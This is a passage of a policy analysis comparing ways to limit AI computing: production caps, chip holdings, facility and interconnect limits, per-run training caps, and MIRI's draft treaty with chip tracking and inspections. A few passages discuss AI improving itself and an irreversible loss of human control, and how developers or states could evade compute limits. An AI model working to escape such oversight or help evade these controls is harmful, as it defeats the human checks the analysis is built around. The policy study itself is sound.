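Developers divide their own chips between customers and research. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus for a planned share sale that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of that went to paying customers and 7% to free users, while at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

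In other estimates, a larger share goes to users. Epoch AI had earlier estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference. The consultancy Deloitte forecast that inference would take two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023.

| Estimate | Serving users | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% |
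| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | About 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 34% | At least 66% |
| All AI computing, 2026 (Deloitte's forecast) | About 67% | About 33% |

These figures can all be roughly right, because Deloitte's covers thousands of organisations that run models but never train one. They are still imprecise, partly because Anthropic's research figure includes its staff's use of Claude to write code, which is inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that the boundary between frontier AI and a company's ordinary business is unclear at Google and Meta, and that counting models served through other companies' clouds could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%.

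AI companies spend only a small part of their research budgets on the training runs that produce finished models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared companies' research budgets with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs took about 10% of the budget at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Final runs probably accounted for a larger share of calculations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

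If all five leading developers resembled OpenAI, their research would take about 19% of the world's working AI chips, and their final training runs would take about 2%.

Many people depend on AI chips for legitimate uses. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, though adoption is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Scientists increasingly use the same commercial services. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged help from AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

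### A hospital network under each limit

A hospital network that rented 100 H100s all year to transcribe consultations and check scans would pay about $1.75 million at $2 an hour per chip, a price within the range Denain and Wu use.

| Limit | Who bears most of the cost | Effect on the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Production cap | Everyone who rents or buys computing power | Higher prices |
| Inference-only production | Companies and scientists who train their own models | They can run approved models but not adapt them |
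| Holdings limit | Large cloud companies, and countries at their ceiling | Their supplier may have to ration chips |
| Facility limit | Owners of the largest sites | Slightly higher prices and slower expansion |
| Interconnect limit | Users of tightly linked computing | Little change for text, long delays for scans |

Computing power is already scarce. The price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would add more than $500,000 to the hospitals' yearly bill. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more than it can supply. A production cap would make the shortage worse, and the effect on prices would depend on how readily customers cut back:

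**price with the cap ÷ price without it = (computing power without the cap ÷ computing power with it)^(1 ÷ elasticity)**

Elasticity here is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a cap leaves the world with 20% less computing power than it would otherwise have had. The price would then be 12% higher with an elasticity of 2, 25% higher with an elasticity of 1, and 56% higher with an elasticity of 0.5. The hospitals would pay between $0.2 million and $1 million more a year. Better software could offset part of this by getting more answers from each chip.

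A limit on chip holdings would affect hospitals through their cloud companies, which would have to decide which customers to stop serving. Anthropic's accounts suggest how a company might decide. If a limit halved Anthropic's computing power and the company kept serving all its users, it would have to cut the computing it uses for research by about three-quarters. It would have a strong reason to do so, since it earned $16.3 billion from customers who cost $2.4 billion to serve. But Anthropic already leaves customers waiting while it spends most of its computing budget on research, so users could not be sure of getting priority. Large customers might fare better than small ones. About 250 organisations spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

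In a country at its ceiling, a hospital's supplier could not add chips, and privacy law might stop the hospital from sending patients' records to a data centre abroad. An exemption for small buyers, like the one in the withdrawn American framework, would let the hospital buy 100 chips of its own.

The hospitals' chips would fit easily under any proposed facility limit, so the limit would affect the network mainly through the cost of extra buildings. Splitting up Colossus 2 would cost roughly $14 billion. Spread over ten years without interest, that is about 12 cents an hour for each H100-equivalent moved, or about $100,000 a year for 100 of them. A freeze on all construction would affect the hospitals more, because they might have to wait for any additional capacity.

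An interconnect limit would barely affect transcription, since text needs little bandwidth. Scans are much larger. A 500-megabyte scan would take over an hour to reach a group of chips through the 1 Mb/s link that Scher and Thiergart propose, compared with half a second at 1 GB/s.

### Weather and physics

Interconnect limits could harm scientific simulation the most. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how each one changes over a short time step. Air moves between boxes, so chips that handle neighbouring regions must exchange values along their shared borders at every step. Many physics simulations work the same way.

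A global weather forecast might, for example, use a grid of squares three kilometres wide, with 100 layers of air. If each group of 128 chips handles a region of 3,200 by 1,600 squares, the region's border contains 960,000 boxes across all layers. If each box holds ten 4-byte numbers, the group has to send about 38 megabytes at every step. A ten-day forecast in 20-second steps takes 43,200 exchanges.

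| Limit on the whole group | Time for one exchange | Exchange time for a ten-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 0.04 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 1 Mb/s | 5 minutes | 5 months |

Real models often exchange wider borders several times per step, so these times are probably too short. A coarser forecast, on squares ten kilometres wide, would fit inside one group and run no slower. The stricter limit would therefore not affect small simulations, but it would make the most detailed forecasts useless unless weather centres were exempt.

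### How much money depends on more chips

In 2026, companies were on course to invest almost $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres, which Epoch AI compares to 3% of American economic output. A halt to chip production would end most of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but some of the spending would remain in the economy because investors could put the money elsewhere.

Developers have also promised to pay for computing power years before they receive it. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's contracts at roughly $800 billion in total, a figure that mixes firm minimums with upper limits and estimates. Together, the five largest would cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice the company's annualized mid-2026 revenue. An earlier Reuters figure, calculated on a different basis and cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*,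 put planned spending at $518 billion or more. Reuters said Anthropic would owe about 80% of that even if it cancelled or used less computing power.

Who lost money under a limit would depend partly on the terms of these contracts. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their chips, so it might have to keep paying for hardware it could not use under a holdings limit. The cloud company Nscale can charge only for capacity it delivers, so it would bear more of the loss if a production cap left it without chips. Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A government could reduce these losses by announcing a limit years ahead, but buyers would then have time to stockpile.

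### The share-price falls of 14 September

Investors seemed to fear that a slowdown in AI development would hurt chip companies. On Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development and other industry leaders agreed, Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4% and the memory maker Micron about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost only 0.5%. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* reported that Intel fell 6% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 11%.

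Shares in suppliers of factory equipment and power fell too. In early trading, ASML was down 6.7%, the toolmaker Lam Research 8% and the fuel-cell company Bloom Energy 8.9%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Shares in the big chip buyers Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Roytburg suggested that investors were separating companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it.

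The pattern is reasonable evidence that investors expected a slowdown to hurt sellers of hardware more than companies that already own a lot of it. It is much weaker evidence of what a limit on chips would cost. Nobody had announced such a limit, and President Trump had already dismissed the warnings. Investors also had other news to consider. OpenAI had just ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, and Mint's *US market crash* notes that markets expected a rise in American interest rates that week. The expected rise may explain little of the fall, since investors already knew about it.

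A price change also reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much harm they expect from it. A 3.3% fall in Nvidia's share price would mean that investors had raised the probability of a slowdown by about seven percentage points if they believed it would destroy half of the company's value, or by 33 points if they believed it would destroy a tenth. The share price does not reflect losses to patients or scientists.

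### Are hardware limits too blunt?

On the rough estimate above, a cap on all AI chips would restrict about four units of other computing for every unit that the leading developers spend on research. The cap might also slow that research less than it slowed other uses. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so American developers could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than one might expect. ChinaTalk means this as reassurance about the race with China, but it also strengthens the case against chip caps. If each step takes ten times as much computing power, halving a developer's chips would set it back by less than a third of a step, while a hospital that lost half its chips could check only half as many scans.

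Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress set five criteria for any policy on AI that automates AI research. A cap on all AI chips does badly on most of them:

| Criterion | How a cap on all AI chips compares |
|---|---|
| Target only development that could cause serious, irreversible harm | It also restricts medicine, science and ordinary business |
| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | It makes existing AI more expensive to run |
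| Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears | Users and chipmakers pay from the start |
| Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | It does so unless every major producer takes part |
| Avoid creating powers that someone is likely to misuse | Officials would control a scarce and valuable supply |

They prefer 23 narrower measures, including public reporting on automated research, protection against AI-driven disruption, and better technology for verifying agreements. They are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they emphasize measures that would be useful either way.

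Supporters of hardware limits can answer that narrow rules are harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous research from permitted work. Fist and colleagues acknowledge in their proposals for verification technology that the tools for this are not ready.

### How a limit could spare ordinary users

A production halt would leave existing chips running. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez argues that if developers stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using today's, which still have much to offer science and medicine. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in development would not cause a "material slowdown" in growth.

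Both were discussing a pause in new models, which would free chips for customers. If Anthropic had moved all its research computing to its users in the first half of 2026, it could have almost tripled the computing available to them. A limit on hardware alone would not require that shift, and it would stop supply from keeping up with demand. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, so holding capacity at its present level would disappoint many customers even if nobody lost existing chips. Governments could reduce the harm by also requiring developers to cut research computing first.

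Producing chips that can only run inference would let supply grow again. Manufacturers already sell chips designed mainly for inference, and Deloitte expected that market to pass $50 billion in 2026, compared with $200 billion or more for general AI chips. But most inference still runs on general chips, and many of the inference chips could probably do some training.

Scientists who train their own models would need shared facilities with ordinary chips. A centre with 100,000 H100s would hold about 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2026. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, its chips could complete about 1,250 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, more than enough for many small projects in biology or physics. They could also complete a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months, so the centre's managers would have to check what each project was training. Hospitals that wanted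 to adapt a model to their own patients would have to apply for time at the centre and send it their patients' records, with identities removed if the centre allowed it.

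## Hardware limits compared with limits on training runs

A cap on the size of each training run would leave hospitals, businesses and most scientists alone, because it restricts only the largest runs. It is harder to check than a limit on hardware, since inspectors have to know what the chips calculated. The table compares it with five hardware limits. The timings in the table are inferences from how each limit works, because no group of countries has yet enforced any of these limits.

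| Limit | What inspectors must see | How soon a breach shows | What it leaves free | How hard it is to reverse | Reliance on chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap | What large groups of chips calculate, and for how long | During the run if someone monitors the chips, otherwise perhaps never | Smaller runs, experiments, inference, chip purchases | Easy, since a developer can start a larger run at once | Low |
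| Production cap | Output of a few factories | Within months, when supplies and deliveries stop matching | Use of every existing chip | Slow, since new chips take months to make | High |
| Inference-only production | Chip designs, factory output and the use of old chips | Before sale, if tests catch a bad design | Running approved models | Slow, since factories must switch back | High |
| Holdings limit | Who owns or uses each chip, and where | At the next count | Any use of the permitted chips | Slow if owners destroyed the excess, fast if they switched it off | Moderate |
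| Facility limit | Chips, power and network links at each site | Often during construction | The number of sites | Months to build a site, days to reconnect cables | Low |
| Interconnect limit | Cables and switches, or chip designs | At the next inspection | Inference and small training runs | Fast for cables, slow for limits inside chips | Low for cables, high for chips |

### Checking a run and checking a chip

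The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists three hardware properties an inspector could measure: operations per second, memory, and the connections between devices. To enforce a cap on individual training runs, an inspector also needs a record of which chips trained which model and for how long. Casper (2025) notes that outsiders can verify the computation behind a model early in its life, but that regulators first have to decide what counts, such as whether to include failed experiments, generating synthetic training data, and training an older model that the new one learned from.

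Timing is a bigger problem, because a run does not break the cap until its total compute passes the limit, so an oversized run looks legal for most of its duration. Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days, so an inspector who visited once a month could miss it. Afterwards the evidence is a file of weights that someone can copy in secret. By contrast, an inspector who misses undeclared chips on one visit can still find them on a later one.

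Governments could lift a per-run cap in a day and lose nothing if they decided it was a mistake. But a country that abandoned the cap could also start a frontier run the same day, on chips it already had.

### Miotti and Wasil's treaty

The argument for capping training runs is that a cap restricts the activity people fear and little else. For example, a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, written while GPT-4 was still among the leading models, sets two thresholds. Countries would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, for both civilian and military use. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could proceed if they followed safety rules such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits. The treaty would not restrict them below 10²¹ FLOP.

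The treaty sets no limit on how many chips anyone may make or own. Countries would report the size and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but only so that others could check what the hardware was doing. Countries would also test emergency plans for stopping a training run before it crossed the upper threshold, or immediately afterwards. An international agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that developers could build human-level AI safely.

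Hardware has since made parts of the draft hard to apply. Colossus 2 could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 minutes, so only an automatic control could stop a run in time. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training implies that the run used 400 to 600 times that limit. A later plan by Miotti and other colleagues set its limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft defines a FLOP as a calculation on 32-bit numbers, but most frontier runs now seem to use 8-bit numbers. Under a literal reading, those calculations would not count toward the limit.

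A country could withdraw on six months' notice. It would keep all its chips during that period and could have data, software and staff ready when the notice expired.

### What a per-run cap misses

A developer can train many models just below the cap. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used enough hardware for ten simultaneous six-month runs of almost 10²⁷ FLOP each. Each of the ten models could specialise in a different field, though together they would not be equal to one model trained with ten times the computation. A developer could also train one model in stages and call each stage a new run, unless the rule counted all the computation that went into the finished system. The draft treaty appears to do this, since its thresholds apply to the computation needed to develop a system.

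Reinforcement learning raises a similar accounting question because inference can make up most of its computation. If inference makes up 77%, a cap that counted only weight updates would allow total computation of more than four times the limit. Counting inference too would close that gap, but inspectors would then have to distinguish inference used for training from inference used to answer customers.

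A cap on the computing used in each training run does not limit how long a finished model may calculate before answering. Regulators could add a separate limit on inference, as Aguirre proposes, but they would then be supervising ordinary use as well as training.

Experiments are probably the largest gap in limits on training runs, since final training runs take only a small part of developers' research budgets. In a small recent example, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued smaller-scale research that will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

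This gap would widen if AI systems took over more of the research, because thousands of automated researchers could work on better algorithms without ever starting a training run large enough to exceed the cap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend that could, with enough computing power, lead to a system that designs its own successor. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that the company expects the pace of progress would then depend almost entirely on the available computing power.

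### What a hardware limit reaches

Small runs, reinforcement learning, long answers and experiments all need chips, so a limit on hardware restricts all of them. Inspectors do not have to decide which category a calculation belongs to. The drawback is that the developer decides what to give up. A company that lost half its chips could keep its most dangerous research running and turn away customers instead.

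In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project propose a rule that falls between hardware limits and limits on training runs. A company would keep its chips, but the rule would cap the share of its computing that goes to capabilities research, which they define to include experiments, data preparation, training and the internal inference that supports them. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

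The rule needs more information than any hardware limit. Companies would log every job with details such as its user, chip type and duration, and sometimes the model, the data and a transcript. Software and staff would then classify each job, and an independent auditor would check the totals. Larsen and Dean admit that "capabilities" is hard to define precisely, since much safety research also makes models more useful. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself at a rapidly increasing rate) by a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

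Neither a per-run cap nor a hardware limit stops better algorithms from increasing what a given amount of computation can achieve. At the slowest rate of algorithmic improvement that Barnett cites, regulators would have to lower a per-run cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-seventh of the original, within three years to hold capability steady. Miotti and Wasil anticipated this, and their treaty provides for an annual conference in Geneva to review the thresholds.

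Regulators can tighten a per-run cap by changing the number, although inspectors would then have to monitor groups of about 6,000 H100s instead of 160,000. Tightening a holdings limit by the same factor would require owners to give up 26 of every 27 chips. But a hardware limit slows the search for better algorithms, while a per-run cap could speed it up, because companies that could not train larger models would have more reason to train efficient ones.

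### Three years of waiting

The two kinds of limit differ most when they end. Compute overhang is hardware that accumulates while its use is restricted and that owners could use as soon as the restriction ends. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. In one case, governments cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP for three years and let chip production continue. In the other, they allow only replacement chips, which keeps the stock at 50 million, and do not limit training runs. In both cases, the largest developer has a tenth of the world's chips and trains for six months.

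| | Per-run cap, stock grows 2.6 times a year | Per-run cap, stock grows 1.5 times a year | Frozen stock, no per-run cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2029 | 880 million | 170 million | 50 million |
| Largest run during the three years | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Largest run once the restriction ends | 5.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

While in force, the per-run cap is about 30 times as strict as the freeze. When the cap ends, the largest possible run jumps 550-fold if chips have kept accumulating at the recent rate, or about 100-fold at the slower rate. Ending the freeze causes no such jump, because developers could already use all their chips and larger runs would have to wait for production to recover. If factories immediately resumed making 33 million H100-equivalents a year, and a tenth of the old stock wore out, the total stock would reach only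 78 million after a year.

The middle column is probably closer to what a per-run cap would produce. Fewer companies would buy chips if they could not use them for larger runs, and the fastest growth would also need an enormous amount of electricity. Most of the extra chips would be in use serving customers, so a developer would have to give up revenue to gather them for one run. Governments could also raise the cap in steps, but nobody could enforce the steps if the agreement collapsed in a dispute.

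A hardware freeze can also leave an overhang. Algorithms keep improving under either kind of limit, and a developer could apply three years of improvements as soon as it had more hardware. Suppliers might stockpile memory or half-finished processors. A facility limit would leave chips spread over many sites, and someone could later connect them.

### When does a pause lower the risk?

Whether a delay makes AI safer depends on what happens during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, written by an economist in November 2026, models a laboratory that divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger is an irreversible loss of control over AI, and it has two sources. State hazard comes from having the current model in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how far the laboratory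 advances, not on how fast. Safety research reduces both:

**monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × the share that safety research has not removed**

A pause stops the step hazard and leaves the state hazard running. It therefore lowers the total risk only if a month of safety research removes more later risk than a month of waiting adds:

**monthly hazard while waiting < share of later risk removed per month × later risk**

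Early in the paper's scenario, waiting removes much more risk than it adds. The first model adds about 0.002 of risk a month, while a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of a later risk of 1.39, or about 0.12. A 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. By the last days of development, the model in use adds about 0.6 a month and little later risk is left to remove, so waiting increases the total risk.

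These figures are assumptions more than findings. The 75% and the 40% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the paper chose the productivity of safety research to match them. It cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates were much lower, at 5% to 10%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the danger continued, late pauses would probably look better because there would be more later risk to reduce.

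The laboratory's use of its chips during the pause also matters, and a freeze on hardware alone does not determine it. If the laboratory gives all its computing to customers, staff still learn from studying models in use, and safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate. If the capability researchers' share goes to safety instead, safety knowledge grows at slightly more than twice the usual rate.

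The model also estimates how much the overhang would offset a pause. Its laboratory's computing doubles every six months, so it has four times as much after a year's pause. If the laboratory then returned to its normal division of computing, the model's equations imply that it would finish in about 11 months the work that would otherwise have taken 18. A 12-month pause would therefore have delayed the final milestone by only about five months. If its computing had not grown during the pause, the delay would have been the full 12 months.

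The same growth can be useful if a regulator controls how the laboratory uses the added computing. After a year, the laboratory could follow its original timetable with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. In the version the paper studies most closely, the laboratory does only safety research for a year and then resumes at the original pace. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The plan needs chips to keep accumulating, so it works better with limits on use than with limits on hardware, provided that inspectors can tell safety research from capability research.

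The paper also limits the delay to 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long the closest rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. To meet the paper's limit on monthly risk, safety research has to halve the final model's hazard almost six times. Even with every chip assigned to it, this takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

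The deadline for the United States may be less tight than it looks. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American developers. It concludes that limits on inputs such as computing power would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

### Amodei's preference for capability thresholds

Some supporters of a slowdown would rather not ration computing at all. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) suggests that the law could slow frontier development either by limiting the computing that companies use for capabilities research or by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safety measures.

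On 30 November he came out in favour of capability thresholds rather than a cap on computing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier developers: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, gives his reason for the preference: thresholds reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap rewards it only for going slower. This fits the essay's wider argument that the danger from AI depends heavily on how carefully people build it, and can be very small if they make good choices.

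The essay proposes no numbers for the thresholds. According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, a qualified agency would set them and could stop a company from training or releasing a model. Amodei would keep hardware controls for China, in the form of export restrictions and limits on remote access to data centres.

Capability thresholds would handle better algorithms better than any limit on computing, because a model that became dangerous with a tenth of the usual FLOP would still exceed the threshold. But capability is hard to measure, since it has no unit comparable to a chip's rated speed. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.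 A regulator that wanted to stop a model before training would also have to predict its capabilities.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes letting developers continue until a model fails a safety review. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, he argues, so reviewers would have to rely on loose judgment while under heavy pressure to approve. Reviews of deployment also ignore theft, since a spy could steal a company's models or training methods even if the company never released anything. And a company that plans to stop only at the last safe moment may find that it is less able to stop than it thought.

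Westover would start with blunter rules, such as limiting the computing that companies use for AI research to zero, or to a tenth of what they used at the end of 2026. He also grants that safety reviews could delay development so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first. A cap on computing carries the same risk, because whoever sets it won't know how much time safety work will need.

His post does not single out Amodei, but Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, applied it to the essay and collected other replies. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objected to the speed limit, under which developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to build the next one. He thought the wait was too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI that humans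 cannot control, and has a bill with Bernie Sanders to impose one.

Others doubted that the rules would bind anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports mandatory risk reports but does not know how to specify one that a reluctant company could not easily game. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised Amodei's essay but questioned his company, Anthropic. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported contained none of the sensible measures Amodei describes. He suggested that someone write the bill the essay calls for, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supported the bill.

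## Combining the limits in one agreement

Each limit leaves gaps that another could close, so an agreement to stop frontier development would probably combine several. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed draft of such an agreement in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using existing AI.

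### The thresholds

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the original figures:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

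The lower limit on post-training targets existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they could try to stop developers from making these models much more capable.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Running at half their rated 8-bit speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The owner of an undeclared cluster this size could therefore easily evade the approval rule, but a banned run would be very slow.

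The draft also counts memory, so a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes is covered no matter how slow its chips are. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together over a network. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run had at least eight B200s, enough to exceed the limit without counting anyone else's chips.

### How the articles fit together

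Five of the draft's 15 articles do most of the work:

| Article | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| VI, chip production | New chips disappear after leaving the factory | Chips already sold |
| V, consolidation | Inspectors cannot reach old chips | What the chips calculate |
| VII, chip use | Declared chips do secret work | Which work is allowed |
| IV, training | Developers train dangerous models on declared chips | Better methods that need less computation |
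| VIII, research | Better methods make the thresholds too loose | Small teams working in secret with ordinary computers |

Inspectors would track each new chip from fabrication until its owner installed it at a declared site. An H100 sold in 2023 would predate this tracking, so its owner would have to declare it if it was part of a covered cluster. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips between sites, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

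At the site, inspectors would check what the chips were doing, for example by rerunning declared work. A company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. It could use only training methods on an approved list.

MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, cap yearly chip production to stop a country from stockpiling hardware before leaving the agreement. The draft sets no fixed limit on how many chips a country may hold or put in one building.

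Consolidating chips in a few large sites makes them easier for inspectors to watch, but it conflicts with a facility limit because a government that abandoned the agreement would have large clusters ready to use. An interconnect limit could reduce this conflict by dividing each site into groups of chips with only slow links between them. Inspectors could still keep the chips in one place, and a government that broke the agreement would have to rewire them before using them as one large cluster.

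Under MIRI's draft, a country that wanted to leave would also have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. MIRI considered stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each superpower shut down the other's chips, but did not include them in the draft. A country willing to break the agreement could ignore the notice period. With 100,000 H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

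### Switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify

If inspectors cannot establish that chips are being used in compliance with the agreement, Article VII requires the owner to turn them off. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off, which is much easier than finding out what a running chip is computing. A site with 100,000 H100s turned off should draw almost none of the 70 megawatts the chips normally need.

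A power meter for the whole site could still miss a small violation. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, less than 0.02% of the site's normal load, and an operator could pass that off as power for lighting or pumps. So inspectors would do better to disconnect and seal the racks as well as read the meter.

The fallback gives owners a strong reason to cooperate. At $2 an hour per chip, an owner who couldn't use 100,000 H100s for a year would lose about $1.75 billion in rent. But according to MIRI, each member of the Executive Council can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. So a government could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips, though its rival would see the veto and could treat it as a warning.

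### The order of work

Governments would do best to start with production records. At the average rate estimated for 2026, factories make about 2.75 million H100-equivalents a month, enough for 17 simultaneous six-month runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Each month without records adds that much hardware for a later census to find. The records would come from a few companies, and governments would need them in a census to check what owners declare.

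The census of existing chips comes next, followed by a registry that records each chip's owner and location. Consolidation has to come after the registry, because inspectors who move unregistered chips cannot tell whether all of them arrived. Binding limits come last, because a government that accepted a limit before the census could not tell whether its rival was complying.

Following this order strictly would be dangerous, however, because developers could train for months while officials counted small clusters. MIRI would therefore begin with the largest clusters. The next table compares MIRI's timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring with the time a cluster of H100s would need for a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP, again assuming the chips run at half their rated 8-bit speed.

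| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Monitoring of all but the largest clusters would begin just before their owners could finish a banned training run started on the day the agreement took effect. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, so inspectors would need to locate them, and preferably be on site, before that day. Governments could then apply the limits to clusters of each size as soon as inspectors had found them, without waiting for the full census.

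The draft agreement gives countries 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but MIRI expects clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents to take up to two years to find. A country still searching for them in good faith after the deadline would be in breach.

### What governments can do before an agreement

Even without a treaty, governments could start tracking chips by requiring chipmakers to record serial numbers and sales, and owners to register clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI also proposes that governments prepare secure buildings for chips that would have to be moved, train inspectors, and install cameras and bandwidth limiters at large sites.

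In MIRI's suggested path to an agreement, the United States and China would first track their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and jointly test inspections only after those steps. In September, the two governments discussed incident notifications, which resemble the secure channels, but the announced results of their talks did not include tracking chips.

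Work on some of the technology also needs to start early. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most ways of verifying an agreement would take years of research. Their list of urgent projects includes inference-only chips, better protection against the theft of weights, and data centres that rival governments both trust to rerun declared work. They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, control which other chips the AI chip could communicate with, and destroy the AI chip if anyone tampered with the enclosure. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology, but they would be more intrusive.

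Barnett, who also works at MIRI, lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible (five) | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI, dangerous models that someone has trained or released |
| Difficult (six) | Untracked chips, a wider supply chain, better distributed training, society's dependence on AI |
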